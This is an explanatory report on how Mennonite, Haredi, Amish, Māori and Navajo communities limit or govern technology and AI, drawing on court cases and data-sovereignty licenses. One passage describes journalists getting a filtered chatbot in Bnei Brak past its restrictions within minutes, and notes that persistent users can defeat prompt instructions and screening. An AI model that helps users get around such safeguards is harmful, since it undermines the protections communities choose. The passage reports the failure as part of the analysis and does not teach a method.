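### Advice among mainstream Mennonites

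Mainstream Mennonites have approached AI without rules of this kind. In *Five things Friday roundup*, a 2026 article for Anabaptist readers, Garber raises five issues and ends each with a question for the community to discuss, which readers can answer however they like. One issue is division within churches, where an AI-generated flyer may put some members off the event it advertises. Another is theft, since technology companies probably trained their models on the *More-With-Less* cookbook, written with the Mennonite Central Committee, a relief agency.

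The closest thing to a rule in the article is the relief agency's AI policy, which allows innovation that fits the agency's values. The policy covers the agency's work, not what Mennonites do at home. Advice like the article's is much easier on dissenters than a shared rule, but it is less likely to lead to devices like the Classic or the kosher phone. A manufacturer needs many customers who want the same features left out, and a shared rule creates that demand.

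### Removing features from AI

Some Haredi leaders began by banning AI completely. *Hasidic approaches to AI* (Cooper, 2025) recounts that in April 2023 the rabbinic court of Skver, a Hasidic group based in New York, forbade AI "in any way and form whatsoever, even via a telephone". The court treated AI as a form of unfiltered internet. Within days Moishy Goldstein, who belongs to the Chabad movement, released Kosher.Chat, a filtered version of ChatGPT. It was not supposed to give authoritative answers on religious law, but it answered such questions when asked. Goldstein told i24NEWS that it drew on whatever information the underlying OpenAI model already had.

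The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* describes a later chatbot that a Baltimore marketing consultant made for communities that have no internet access for religious reasons. KosherGPT and RavGPT came after it. Cooper finds it unclear whether rabbis supervise these chatbots or what standard makes them kosher, whereas a committee oversees kosher phones.

A chatbot's features are also harder to remove than a computer's. Hoover could delete the address book because it was a separate part, but a language model has no separate part for theology that a developer could delete without affecting its ability to help with machinery and invoices. Developers therefore usually tell the model which subjects to avoid, or they screen its inputs and outputs, and a persistent user can often get around both.

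Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested a filtered chatbot at a computer center in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel. The computer had the strictest level of filtering, and the filter company says it inserts instructions into the AI. Within minutes the chatbot was discussing homosexuality and theologies that deny a supreme being. It also encouraged a user posing as a religious student to join the army, against the advice of his rabbis. The test covered only one filter, and the journalists were trying to defeat it. But a Haredi man named David told Spiriton that there is always a way around such software, and that several of his friends had removed the stricter filters because they made AI useless for work.

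The leaders of Ger, another Hasidic group, have tried to restrict how members use AI by forbidding free conversation with it, even for earning a living. They permit limited, filtered tools that produce technical output without a conversation, under the guidance of an oversight center. This is closer to the Mennonites' steel wheels, because a program that turns measurements into a price quote gives its user little chance to ask about God. But the restriction also gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model useful, and it works only if the tool stays as it was when the center approved it. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) reports that a customer in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, asked a technician to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp on his phone. The technician had been making devices kosher for ten years and had never had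 such a request.

An Amish man in Holmes County found that even a phone without apps can reach a chatbot by an ordinary call. In Israel the rabbinical committee can block chatbot numbers, but Israel National News notes that the United States has no equivalent. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that Haredi leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 and planned a communal fast and an effort to promote phones that block AI. Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that Haredi Jews have no central governing body, so the decision did not bind them all, and some groups mocked it.

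Manufacturers responded, and by February Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Orthodox educators, listed several phones that now blocked AI chatbots. It advised schools that blocking a small set of numbers would deal with most of the problem, although anyone can create a new number that forwards calls to a chatbot.

The head of the Satmar Hasidim was less hopeful in May. In an address reported by Israel National News, he said families had been able to keep computers and smartphones out of the home, but "this time there is no such solution". He told his followers to report anyone they knew had a connection to AI. A community can avoid much of this supervision when the limit is built into the device, as with steel wheels or a missing modem. Otherwise it has to supervise people, which is more intrusive and may not work. In an informal 2025 survey cited by NEWSru.co.il, 94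 percent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week. People who answer such a survey may be more connected than their neighbors, so the true share could be much lower.

An offline model would solve part of the problem. Some language models are small enough to run on one computer without an internet connection, so a machine like the Classic could in principle include one. The model would be identical in every unit and change only when the maker changed it. It would still answer questions about anything it had learned in training, unless the maker limited it to a few fixed tasks, such as drafting an invoice. No AI device designed for plain communities is well known. The closest Haredi-adjacent example is Rav Dicta, a chatbot that NEWSru.co.il says grew out of a suggestion from Chabad in 2025. It answers from rabbinic literature, and its creator, Moshe Koppel,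 intends it for study, not as a replacement for a rabbi.

Some members benefit when the filters fail. Malki, 21, told Spiriton that she grew up believing the organizations that help people leave Haredi society were monsters, and did not dare contact them until a year after she left. While her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, she asked an AI chatbot about work, life outside and how to tell them she was leaving. A filter that worked as her rabbis wanted would have blocked those conversations.

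## When the law exempts the Amish

When state law requires a device that a church district keeps out of its members' homes, the members have to comply, break the law or obtain an exemption. The Amish and Old Order Mennonites have obtained several exemptions, some from legislatures and some from courts.

### Two more years of school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) began when three fathers in New Glarus, Wisconsin, kept their children out of school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and state law required them to attend until 16. A local court fined each father five dollars. The US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion, entitled the fathers to an exemption.

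Chief Justice Burger weighed the harm to the Amish against the state's reasons for requiring high school. He wrote that high school would take teenagers away from their community at the age when they learned its work and prepared to decide about baptism, and would teach them to value competition and worldly success. Wisconsin argued that citizens need enough education to vote and support themselves. Burger agreed, but he thought one or two more years of school would add little. Amish teenagers went on learning farm and household work from adults, and their communities had a long record of supporting themselves. The exemption therefore applied only after eighth grade.

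Justice Douglas objected that the Court had consulted the parents and not the children. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious views were against high school. Douglas accepted the exemption in her case but would have sent the other two cases back so a judge could ask those children what they wanted. A child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and leaving school at 14 could rule that out for good.

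The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had claimed they were keeping their children at home against the children's wishes. That is a fair point about who was on trial, but it doesn't address how the exemption affects the children. A 14-year-old has no vote in the church and has promised it nothing. If she later decides against baptism, she will look for work with an eighth-grade education because of a choice her parents made and the Court approved.

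### What members give up to leave Social Security

Congress created a different kind of exemption in 1965. Many Amish regard Social Security, the federal pension and disability program, as insurance that takes over a duty church members owe one another. In 1961 federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay. Since 1965, a self-employed person has been able to apply to stop paying Social Security and Medicare taxes under these conditions:

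- The person belongs to a recognized religious sect and follows its established teachings.
- Because of those teachings, the person conscientiously opposes accepting benefits from any public or private insurance that pays for death, disability, old age, retirement or medical care.
- The person gives up all Social Security and Medicare benefits, including any that would come through someone else's earnings, such as a spouse's.
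- No such benefit has become payable to the person already.
- The sect has existed continuously since the end of 1950.
- For a substantial time, the sect has provided for its dependent members in a way that is reasonable given how its members generally live.

The exemption is close to an exchange, in which the government gives up the tax and no longer owes the benefits, and the church has to show that it already provides the support the program would have provided. A member who leaves the sect loses the exemption and starts paying the tax. A retirement pension normally takes ten years of covered work, so someone who leaves at 60 may have to wait until 70 for one. The law therefore adds a financial cost to leaving the church, on top of any penalty the church itself imposes.

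Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter in Pennsylvania, tried to extend the exemption to employers. He employed several other Amish men but did not withhold Social Security tax from their wages or pay his share. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that paying violated his faith but unanimously ruled against him. Chief Justice Burger wrote that people who go into business by choice cannot impose the limits of their conscience on a system that binds everyone else in that business. He added that exempting an employer would impose the employer's religion on his employees, who would lose their coverage, and that if one church could refuse this tax, others could refuse to pay taxes that fund wars.

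Justice Stevens agreed with the result but not with the worry about cost. He noted that the Amish took care of their own, so exempting them would probably save the government more in benefits than it lost in tax. Congress seems to have come to agree, since in 1988 it extended the exemption to employers and their employees when both belong to such a sect and both have applied. An Amish employer must still pay the tax for a worker who isn't a member.

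### The tests a court applies

In *Yoder* the state had to show a strong reason for refusing an exemption. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement for most laws in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Oregon had refused unemployment benefits to two drug counselors who lost their jobs for taking peyote at a Native American Church ceremony. The Court held that a religious objection does not excuse anyone from a neutral law that applies generally. The majority thought a society that allowed such exemptions "would be courting anarchy", because people could demand them for almost any civic duty.

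*Miller v. McDonald* (2026), a school vaccination ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, sets out the steps that judges now follow. They first ask whether the law is neutral, meaning that officials did not act out of hostility to a religion or restrict a practice because it was religious. They then ask whether the law applies generally. It does not if it treats comparable secular conduct better than religious conduct, or if officials can grant exemptions at their own discretion. A law that passes both tests needs only a rational connection to a legitimate government aim. If it fails either, the government must meet strict scrutiny by proving that the law serves an interest "of the highest order" and is narrowly tailored to it.

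Oddly, a government is usually safer from legal challenge if it exempts nobody. Once a county lets its staff waive a rule for good reasons, it has to explain why religion isn't one of them.

In the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 (RLUIPA), Congress restored a stricter test for some zoning laws. If a zoning law substantially burdens someone's religious exercise, and officials judge each property individually, the government must prove that the burden serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The claimant does not have to show hostility to religion or find a secular exception.

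### Septic tanks and steel wheels

*Mast v. Fillmore County* shows how much the choice of test matters. Swartzentruber Amish families in southeastern Minnesota objected on religious grounds to installing septic tanks for gray water, which comes from baths, laundry and dishes. They offered to drain it through basins filled with wood chips instead. The county and the state pollution agency insisted on tanks, and the Minnesota courts at first sided with the government.

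In 2021 the US Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the state court to reconsider. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that officials could not rely on a general interest in clean water. They needed evidence about these particular farms, and they had to explain why other states accepted wood-chip basins and why Minnesota let campers and hunters throw gray water on the ground. In 2023 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled for the Amish under RLUIPA because the government had not supplied that proof. The families didn't have to prove their basins were harmless. If the burden had been on them, they might well have lost, since soil tests and expert witnesses are expensive.

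The Groffdale Mennonites won their case over steel-wheeled tractors in Iowa under the ordinary constitutional test. Mitchell County had spent about $9 million resurfacing roads and in 2009 banned steel wheels from them. A sheriff's deputy then cited Matthew Zimmerman, a young member of the church, for driving his tractor on one. In *Mitchell County v. Zimmerman* (2012), the Iowa Supreme Court found no hostility to Mennonites in the ban. But state law let school buses use tire studs and ice grips, which also damage pavement, so the ban did not apply generally and had to survive strict scrutiny. It failed because the county could have let the tractors use the roads and found a way to recover the cost of repairs.

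In this case the exempt group did impose a cost on its neighbors, and the court suggested that the county bill the group for it. That works for pavement, because an engineer can estimate the damage and money can pay for repairs.

### School vaccination in New York

No payment of that kind is available in the vaccination case. From 1966, New York let parents with sincere religious objections send unvaccinated children to school. The legislature ended this exemption in June 2019, after the worst American measles outbreak in over 25 years, and kept one only for children whom a vaccine might harm. In 2022 the state fined three Amish schools, each serving one community, a total of $118,000. The maximum fine is $2,000 per unvaccinated child per day, but the health department charged two of the schools for only one day per child. Dygert Road School's $52,000 fine therefore covers 26 pupils. If the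 department fined that school at the maximum rate for every day of a 180-day school year after the two-week grace period, it would owe more than $8 million.

The schools and parents argued that the medical exemption made the law unequal. The Second Circuit disagreed, because excusing a child whom a vaccine would injure serves the law's purpose of protecting health, while excusing a religious objector works against it. The court also found no real discretion in the medical exemption, since doctors must follow set medical standards and renew the certificate each year. The Amish also pointed out that they are few and live apart, but the judges answered that nearly all the pupils in these schools are unvaccinated, which is the kind of cluster that had alarmed legislators. In the 2019 debate, one senator described 44 measles cases that the New York City health department had traced to one child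 with a religious exemption.

Their other argument relied on *Yoder*. Several courts had limited that decision to the Amish and high school, until the Supreme Court revived it in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), which let parents withdraw young children from lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religion. Under *Mahmoud*, a law that burdens parents as Wisconsin's did is subject to strict scrutiny even if it is neutral and general. In December 2025 the Court set aside the Second Circuit's ruling against the Amish schools and asked it to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. According to the Harvard Law Review Forum essay *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

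The Second Circuit ruled for New York again on June 30, 2026. It held that *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* concern interference with a child's religious development, and that the vaccination law "does not regulate what children are taught". The Amish had argued that an injection is worse than a lesson, because parents can contradict a lesson at home but cannot undo a vaccine. The judges thought this argument confused how large a burden is with what kind of burden it is. By that reasoning, parents would have a much stronger claim against a compulsory AI tutor than against an AI system that schedules the school buses, even if the scheduling disrupted their lives more.

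In *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*, an article critical of the state, Curtis (2026) reports that the schools have asked the Supreme Court to step in a second time. Their first petition also asked the Court to reconsider the *Smith* rule (SCOTUSblog, *Miller v. McDonald*). As of early December 2026, the Court does not seem to have decided on the new request.

In a similar dispute on December 3, the Court refused to order a religious exemption for the son of James Childs, a Maine father. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it. Because turning down an emergency request like this one doesn't settle the legal question, the refusal is only weak evidence of what the Court will do with the Amish schools.

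If the schools lose, the parents can vaccinate their children, teach them at home or move. They say learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development, so they regard home teaching as a loss too. Curtis predicts that many Amish would leave the state. One of the schools' lawyers counts 45 states that still allow religious exemptions, so families could move, though this would be expensive for those that farm.

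### Online permits in Mille Lacs County

The dispute in Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, is the closest precedent for a government service that people can reach only through AI. The Amish there were willing to apply for building permits, and their first objection was to the only way of applying. In the earlier disputes, they objected to what the law required.

Almost everything known about this case comes from lawyers for the Amish. According to a news release by First Liberty, a religious freedom legal organization, the county moved its permit applications entirely online in 2022 and refused for several months to make exceptions. Two Old Order congregations there don't use the internet. The county brought back paper forms after a state legislator intervened, but it began charging $50 for each paper application, and almost nobody except the Amish files one. The release adds that the county also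 refuses permits to Amish builders who will not meet all of its building code's modern requirements.

Many of the Amish built their homes and workshops anyway, and the county prosecuted. The demand letter from First Liberty, Harvard Law School's Religious Freedom Clinic and a private law firm mentions dozens of alleged violations and criminal cases, as well as reports of outstanding arrest warrants. At least one man went to jail, though the lawyers' explanations do not quite match. The letter attributes this to fines and court appearances he could not keep up with, while the release describes a man convicted and jailed "for simply building and living in his home". Both could be true of the same person, but missing court dates is a different offense from lacking a permit.

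It is also unclear what online permits had to do with the jailing. *First Liberty* (Hallowell, 2026), an article for the Christian site Faithwire, quotes the lawyer Ryan Gardner as saying that the man had lived in his house for about five years before the county cited him. Depending on the date of the citation, he may have built the house before the county moved its permits online.

The letter threatened a lawsuit unless the county agreed by September 8, 2026, to discuss a settlement. The county's only reported reply is that lawyers cannot comment on ongoing cases. Hallowell, writing ten days after the deadline, describes warrants as still in force and mentions neither a settlement nor a suit. The county may have reasons that it has not made public. Paper forms take staff time to type in, and a building code protects firefighters and later buyers as well as the family that builds.

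The Amish's legal case seems strongest on the form. The county's ordinance lets it exempt buildings from the certificate they otherwise need, and officials who have that kind of discretion but refuse to grant religious exemptions risk strict scrutiny. Paper permits are also clearly workable, since the county used them before 2022 and went back to them within months. The letter also relies on Minnesota's constitution, which the state's supreme court has called "of a distinctively stronger character" than the First Amendment, so the Amish may be entitled to an exemption even from an evenhanded rule.

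The building code is a harder case. RLUIPA covers zoning and landmark laws, and the county could argue that a code about how to construct a house is neither. Even if the Act applies, a court would ask which requirements the Amish reject and who could get hurt. The letter's main response is that neighboring counties accommodate the same practices, which is useful evidence that milder rules can work but doesn't prove that a milder version of every rule would.

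Suppose an agency accepted building permit applications only through a chatbot. A resident who refused to use it would be in the same position as these families in 2022, unable to get a permit and liable to prosecution for building without one. Restoring a paper form would solve that problem, though if the form carried a fee, residents would have to pay to avoid the chatbot. But if the agency also used AI to assess the paper applications, a resident who avoided the chatbot would still have their house plans evaluated by an AI system.

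### Costs to others and the need for a religion

Exemptions are easiest to defend when the burden falls on the group that asks for them. Exempt Amish workers give up their pensions, and their churches look after them in old age. Lee lost partly because the burden would have fallen on his employees, and the New York schools lost partly because measles spreads. But this is a tendency, not a rule that judges apply. The Mennonites' tractors damaged public roads, yet the Mennonites won because Iowa had exempted school buses. The children in *Yoder* bore a burden they had not chosen, and only Douglas treated that as a reason to hesitate.

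A refusal to use AI could slightly inconvenience other people or put them at risk. If a family files on paper, county staff have some extra typing to do. A hospital that turned down AI tools for finding security flaws in its software could expose its patients' records, and the patients may not share its objection.

Most of these exemptions also require a religious basis. Burger wrote in *Yoder* that if the Amish had rejected modern values as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, their reasons would have been philosophical and personal, and the Constitution would not have protected them. RLUIPA protects only religious exercise. The Social Security exemption is narrower still because it excludes churches founded after 1950, however well they care for their members.

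Beverly Butcher, a West Virginia coal miner, benefited from this distinction. His employer, Consol Energy, introduced a hand scanner to record working hours, and he refused to use it because he feared it was connected to the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company had already let two workers with injured hands type a number on a keypad instead. A jury found that it should have accommodated Butcher as well, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. A coworker who objected only because he didn't want the company to keep a scan of his hand could not have brought the same claim.

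The law has occasionally defined religion broadly. During the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court read the draft exemption for conscientious objectors to include people whose moral beliefs against all war were held as deeply as religious ones, even if they did not believe in God. That reading helped individuals with a settled belief about killing. A similar reading would do less for a town that voted 60 to 40 against an AI system because of jobs, or for a union whose members each had a different reason for objecting.

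Legislatures can still write exemptions on secular grounds, as New York did for children whom a vaccine might harm and Mille Lacs County did for buildings in general. But a group whose exemption rests only on a statute can lose it if the legislature repeals that statute. Maine's legislature removed the state's religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, and NPR reports that 71 percent of voters approved the change in a referendum a year later.

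## Te Hiku Media and control of Māori speech data

The Amish have mostly sought legal permission to stay out of a system. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wants computers to understand its language and has built its own speech technology. But it will not give its recordings to outside companies, and it has written a license for anyone who uses its tools.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

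Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes it as mainly a claim of groups, not of individuals. Māori, who make up about 17 percent of New Zealand's population, base the claim partly on the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, which upholds their authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. New Zealand law recognizes the Māori language, te reo Māori, as a taonga, and the national forum of tribal leaders regards data as one too.

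The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* reprints parts of the principles that Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published in 2018. Under these principles, Māori should decide which Māori data is open and which is controlled, the data should be stored in New Zealand whenever possible, and the rights of the group override those of an individual in some contexts.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply similar ideas to Indigenous peoples everywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 to complement existing advice to scientists on making data easy to find and reuse. That advice paid little attention to who gains from the reuse. Neither set of principles is law.

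### Speech recognition from Kaitaia

Te Hiku Media dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes, or *iwi*, around the town of Kaitaia. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's account of its history, describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started its digital work. The next year Te Hiku launched its own website for its recordings, so that the 84 percent of tribal members who live outside the region could hear them.

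Te Hiku later digitized thousands of hours of old audio and found that transcribing it by hand was very slow. Software could do the job, but training it to match sounds to words first required labeled speech (recordings paired with accurate transcripts). In the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Te Hiku's technology chief explains that the station built the software itself because "Big tech didn't (yet) care" (Mahelona, 2022).

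In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers around the country for recordings. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a study of public participation in AI, reports that they recorded and annotated 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku attributes this response to the trust it had earned as a tribal radio station. A technology company without that history would probably have collected much less.

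Developers usually judge speech recognition software by its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 percent to 10 percent as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team adopted a newer model design. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives an accuracy of 92 percent for te reo and 82 percent for speech that mixes te reo and English. All these figures come from Te Hiku or from NVIDIA, which supplies Te Hiku's chips and software, and Te Hiku measured its error rate on a test set it compiled itself.

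Before Te Hiku releases a model, it checks the error rate and has language specialists read the transcripts. Leoni and colleagues describe a new version that had a better score but no longer handled a northern pronunciation reliably. In the far north, people say "hakarongo" for the word spelled "whakarongo", which means to listen. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes split them into gibberish. Te Hiku held it back because it answers to the five tribes who speak this way. A company that supports a hundred languages might well have released it for its better average. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English recordings had caused the fault. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of Māori with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages.

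### The Kaitiakitanga License

*Kaitiakitanga* means something like guardianship. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its Kaitiakitanga License tries to express that relationship in terms outsiders can sign. One version, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the interface that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's speech tools. Another, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, covers a transcription website, and a third covers Rongo, a pronunciation app.

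The first condition concerns who may use the tools. Te Hiku grants access to people whose intentions it judges to fit Māori values and *tikanga*, or customs. Kukutai reports that users of the interface must also sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku explains in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, updated in October 2023, that it cannot answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

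The license also prohibits people from using the interface for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori language, to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. The version for the transcription website prohibits building Māori language models as well. Te Hiku Media itself may use recordings that people share through Rongo to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but it promises to keep to purposes that fit the license's values and help revive the language.

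Te Hiku remains the guardian of its tools and can change the license as it sees fit. But people who upload their own recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings and choose whether Te Hiku may learn from them.

Finally, any benefit from the data must return to its source, and Te Hiku reinvests it in the language. The license doesn't set a percentage or a formula. Rongo's terms don't provide for paying the person who made a recording, so the return is collective and depends on how well Te Hiku spends the money.

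An open-source license, by contrast, gives everyone permission in advance, so a company can take the material, sell what it makes from it and never contact the people who produced it. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from free data and that openness would mainly help outsiders. Birhane and colleagues see this risk in Masakhane, a community of more than 400 volunteers who work on machine translation for African languages and share their data. Companies could use that data to improve their products while the speakers gain little. Te Hiku builds on other people's open-source software, including NVIDIA's, without opening its own data. That is consistent with an argument about unequal resources, though a developer who gave software away might still find the arrangement one-sided.

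The license also goes further than individual consent. Rongo processes recordings on the user's phone, and Te Hiku receives one only if the user decides to share it. Once a recording is shared, Te Hiku becomes its guardian and decides about each later use. This spares speakers repeated notices about uses they would struggle to evaluate, and leaves those decisions to people who know the language and the technology. But speakers lose much of their say over how their recordings are used, and Rongo's terms don't describe a way to take a recording back.

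Whether Te Hiku can speak for everyone concerned is less clear. Its authority comes from five northern tribes, but the recordings came from speakers across the country, whose own tribes may never have discussed the matter. Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, has called Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercializing the language, and complains that nobody objects until commercialization threatens a Māori-owned business. Te Hiku's ban on building language models with the transcription website also applies to other Māori developers, who have no vote on the decision, though Te Hiku may have good reasons to refuse them.

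### Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours that it had labeled as Māori. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues objected on Te Hiku's behalf in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023).

In the extracts that the Open University reprints, Te Hiku Media's team admit they were excited about adapting OpenAI's Whisper into a bilingual model. They then asked where OpenAI had found the speech data. Willison (2023) quotes their central question, which was who gave the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to build on it. They also argued that only Māori should sell Māori language as a service, and that authoritarian governments could adapt such a model to spy on Indigenous groups. OpenAI did not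 respond to a request for comment for Context's article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori data. Another developer replied that only OpenAI could do that, because only OpenAI had the training data. He suggested blocking the code that sets Whisper's output to Māori. This would stop the output without removing what the model had learned, and each user would have to choose to do it. Mahelona joined the discussion to say that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was and how OpenAI had obtained it, and that it did not want the data itself.

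The Kaitiakitanga License was of little use here because OpenAI had never signed it. A license sets conditions for permission, so a company that doesn't need permission can ignore them. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licenses, acknowledges that its own licenses have the same limit. Copyright law determines whether a company needs permission to train on audio from the web, and Context called that law a gray area in 2023. Even a strict copyright law might not give Te Hiku what it wants, since copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it, and no one owns a language in that sense.

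It is also unclear how much Māori speech OpenAI took, or whether any of it came from Te Hiku. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reports that language-sorting software mislabeled some of the audio. Most of the supposedly Welsh speech in Whisper's translation data was English. The Māori total could contain similar errors.

Te Hiku gets better protection from hosting its own archive of recordings. Mahelona advises other communities not to store data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. Google's terms, for example, let it create new works from what people upload. Hosting the archive itself protects Te Hiku's labeled speech, which is the hardest part to replace, but it doesn't protect te reo as a whole, because other people post Māori speech online and a company that scrapes the web needs only some of it.

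### Tools and law since the dispute

Te Hiku has continued to hold that communities should control their own data. In November 2025, Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* described Māori families in New Zealand and abroad using Te Hiku's services every day to hear interviews, watch ceremonies and practice pronunciation. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said, "Each community must maintain control of its data." Two years earlier, he had told Context that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialize its data and was talking to other Indigenous communities about sharing its technology with them.

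*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a small project in which two other researchers, Keegan and Eng, built a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds. They adapted an existing set of Māori pronunciation rules, so the model had less to learn from the recordings. The voice runs on a local machine without an internet connection, so its users need not send any speech to a company. Speech recognition would need far more than eight hours of recordings, because it has to work for everyone who speaks to it, while a synthetic voice only has to speak in one way.

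Kukutai wrote in April 2024 that New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognize collective privacy. That still seems to be true in December 2026. A research team called TiNT developed a Māori Data Privacy Framework in 2025 and has examined how useful it is to Ngāti Tiipa, one of the 33 tribes and subtribes of the Waikato confederation. The framework may help a tribe decide what to allow, but it cannot bind an outside company. Some officials have voluntarily adopted Te Hiku's approach. A government lab uses the Kaitiakitanga License by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

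### Whether refusal leaves the language worse off

If Māori keep their recordings from the largest developers, those developers' products may work badly in te reo, and people may find English easier to use. Whisper's results give this objection some support. It got 38.5 percent of the words wrong on a standard test in Māori and 4.2 percent in English, and across languages the amount of training data predicted its accuracy well. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Google researchers, argues that language models could help communities preserve endangered languages, but also warns against taking data in exploitative ways. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, and many of those learners will presumably use phones and apps made by large foreign companies.

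Jones agrees that AI can help revive Indigenous languages. Te Hiku replies that Māori should build the tools or decide who does, and that it has built a good one without giving its data away. The tool's 10 percent error rate can't be compared directly with Whisper's 38.5 percent, because the tests were different and Whisper's result dates from 2022. Te Hiku also argues that a carelessly built model does harm by repeating grammatical mistakes that learners may not recognize.

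Whisper's results also suggest that scraping is an inefficient way to serve a small language. Across languages, the error rate halved with every sixteenfold increase in training data. Halving the Māori error rate twice would bring it just below 10 percent but would take 256 times as much audio. That is about 350,000 hours, more than half of everything OpenAI used for all languages together. Te Hiku reached 10 percent with about 5,000 hours that its staff had selected and checked. The comparison is rough, because the trend is an average and a better model design can reduce errors without more data.

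It is harder to establish how well the newest general-purpose models handle te reo, because researchers are still testing speech recognition on very small samples. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), for example, used one interview of nine and a half minutes, in which the speakers switch between English, te reo and Chinese languages. The better the large models do without Te Hiku's recordings, the less Māori speakers and others who rely on the companies' products lose from its refusal to share them, but the less Te Hiku has to bargain with.

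Te Hiku's reply is weaker for chatbots than for transcription. A large language model needs enormous amounts of text, and a University of Waikato report on building one for Māori treats the small number of speakers as an obstacle. The report also covers cheaper methods that adapt an existing model. A Māori speaker who wants to ask a chatbot about a medical problem in te reo will therefore probably depend on a large company's model for some time, either directly or through a Māori model built on top of it. The University of Auckland's *Hey, Siri* (2022), by speech researchers who support community control, says of the community-led approach that "we do not yet know if it will work".

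## The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research

Te Hiku Media could not bind OpenAI, which had never signed its license. The Navajo Nation has more power over outsiders because it is a government, with a legislature, courts and a territory that covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. In 2002 it stopped genetic research on its land until it had rules for that research, and it is still writing them.

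### What a researcher has to do

The Navajo Nation Council, the Nation's legislature, passed a research code in 1995, and the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board dates from 1996. The code's policy is to keep people in the territory free from "unreasonably harmful, intrusive, ill-conceived, or otherwise offensive" research.

Most American studies of people need approval from an institutional review board, a panel that checks the risks to participants and usually belongs to the researcher's university. The Navajo board does this job for the Nation and, its chair explains, for the local branch of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans (Becenti-Pigman, in *Message from Chair*). A researcher therefore can't avoid the board by recruiting patients at a federal clinic on Navajo land.

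The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* set out twelve phases. The researcher first finds a partner in the community and another among the Nation's programs. The board then screens the application and hears the researcher present it at a meeting. It may send a sensitive proposal, or one that tests an experimental drug, to an outside reviewer first.

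The other eight phases cover the study and what happens afterwards. The researcher reports the findings, goes through the data with the board, submits a final report and a plan for sharing the results, and presents them to the community. The board also reviews manuscripts before publication, so it has a say in the conclusions as well as the methods. In the last phase, the researcher transfers the data to the Nation.

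According to the University of Arizona's summary, *Navajo Nation Key Research Requirements*, the tribe owns a study's data and reports, and any equipment bought for it. The board also requires hearings before, during and after the research with groups such as school boards, clinics and chapters (the Nation's local governments).

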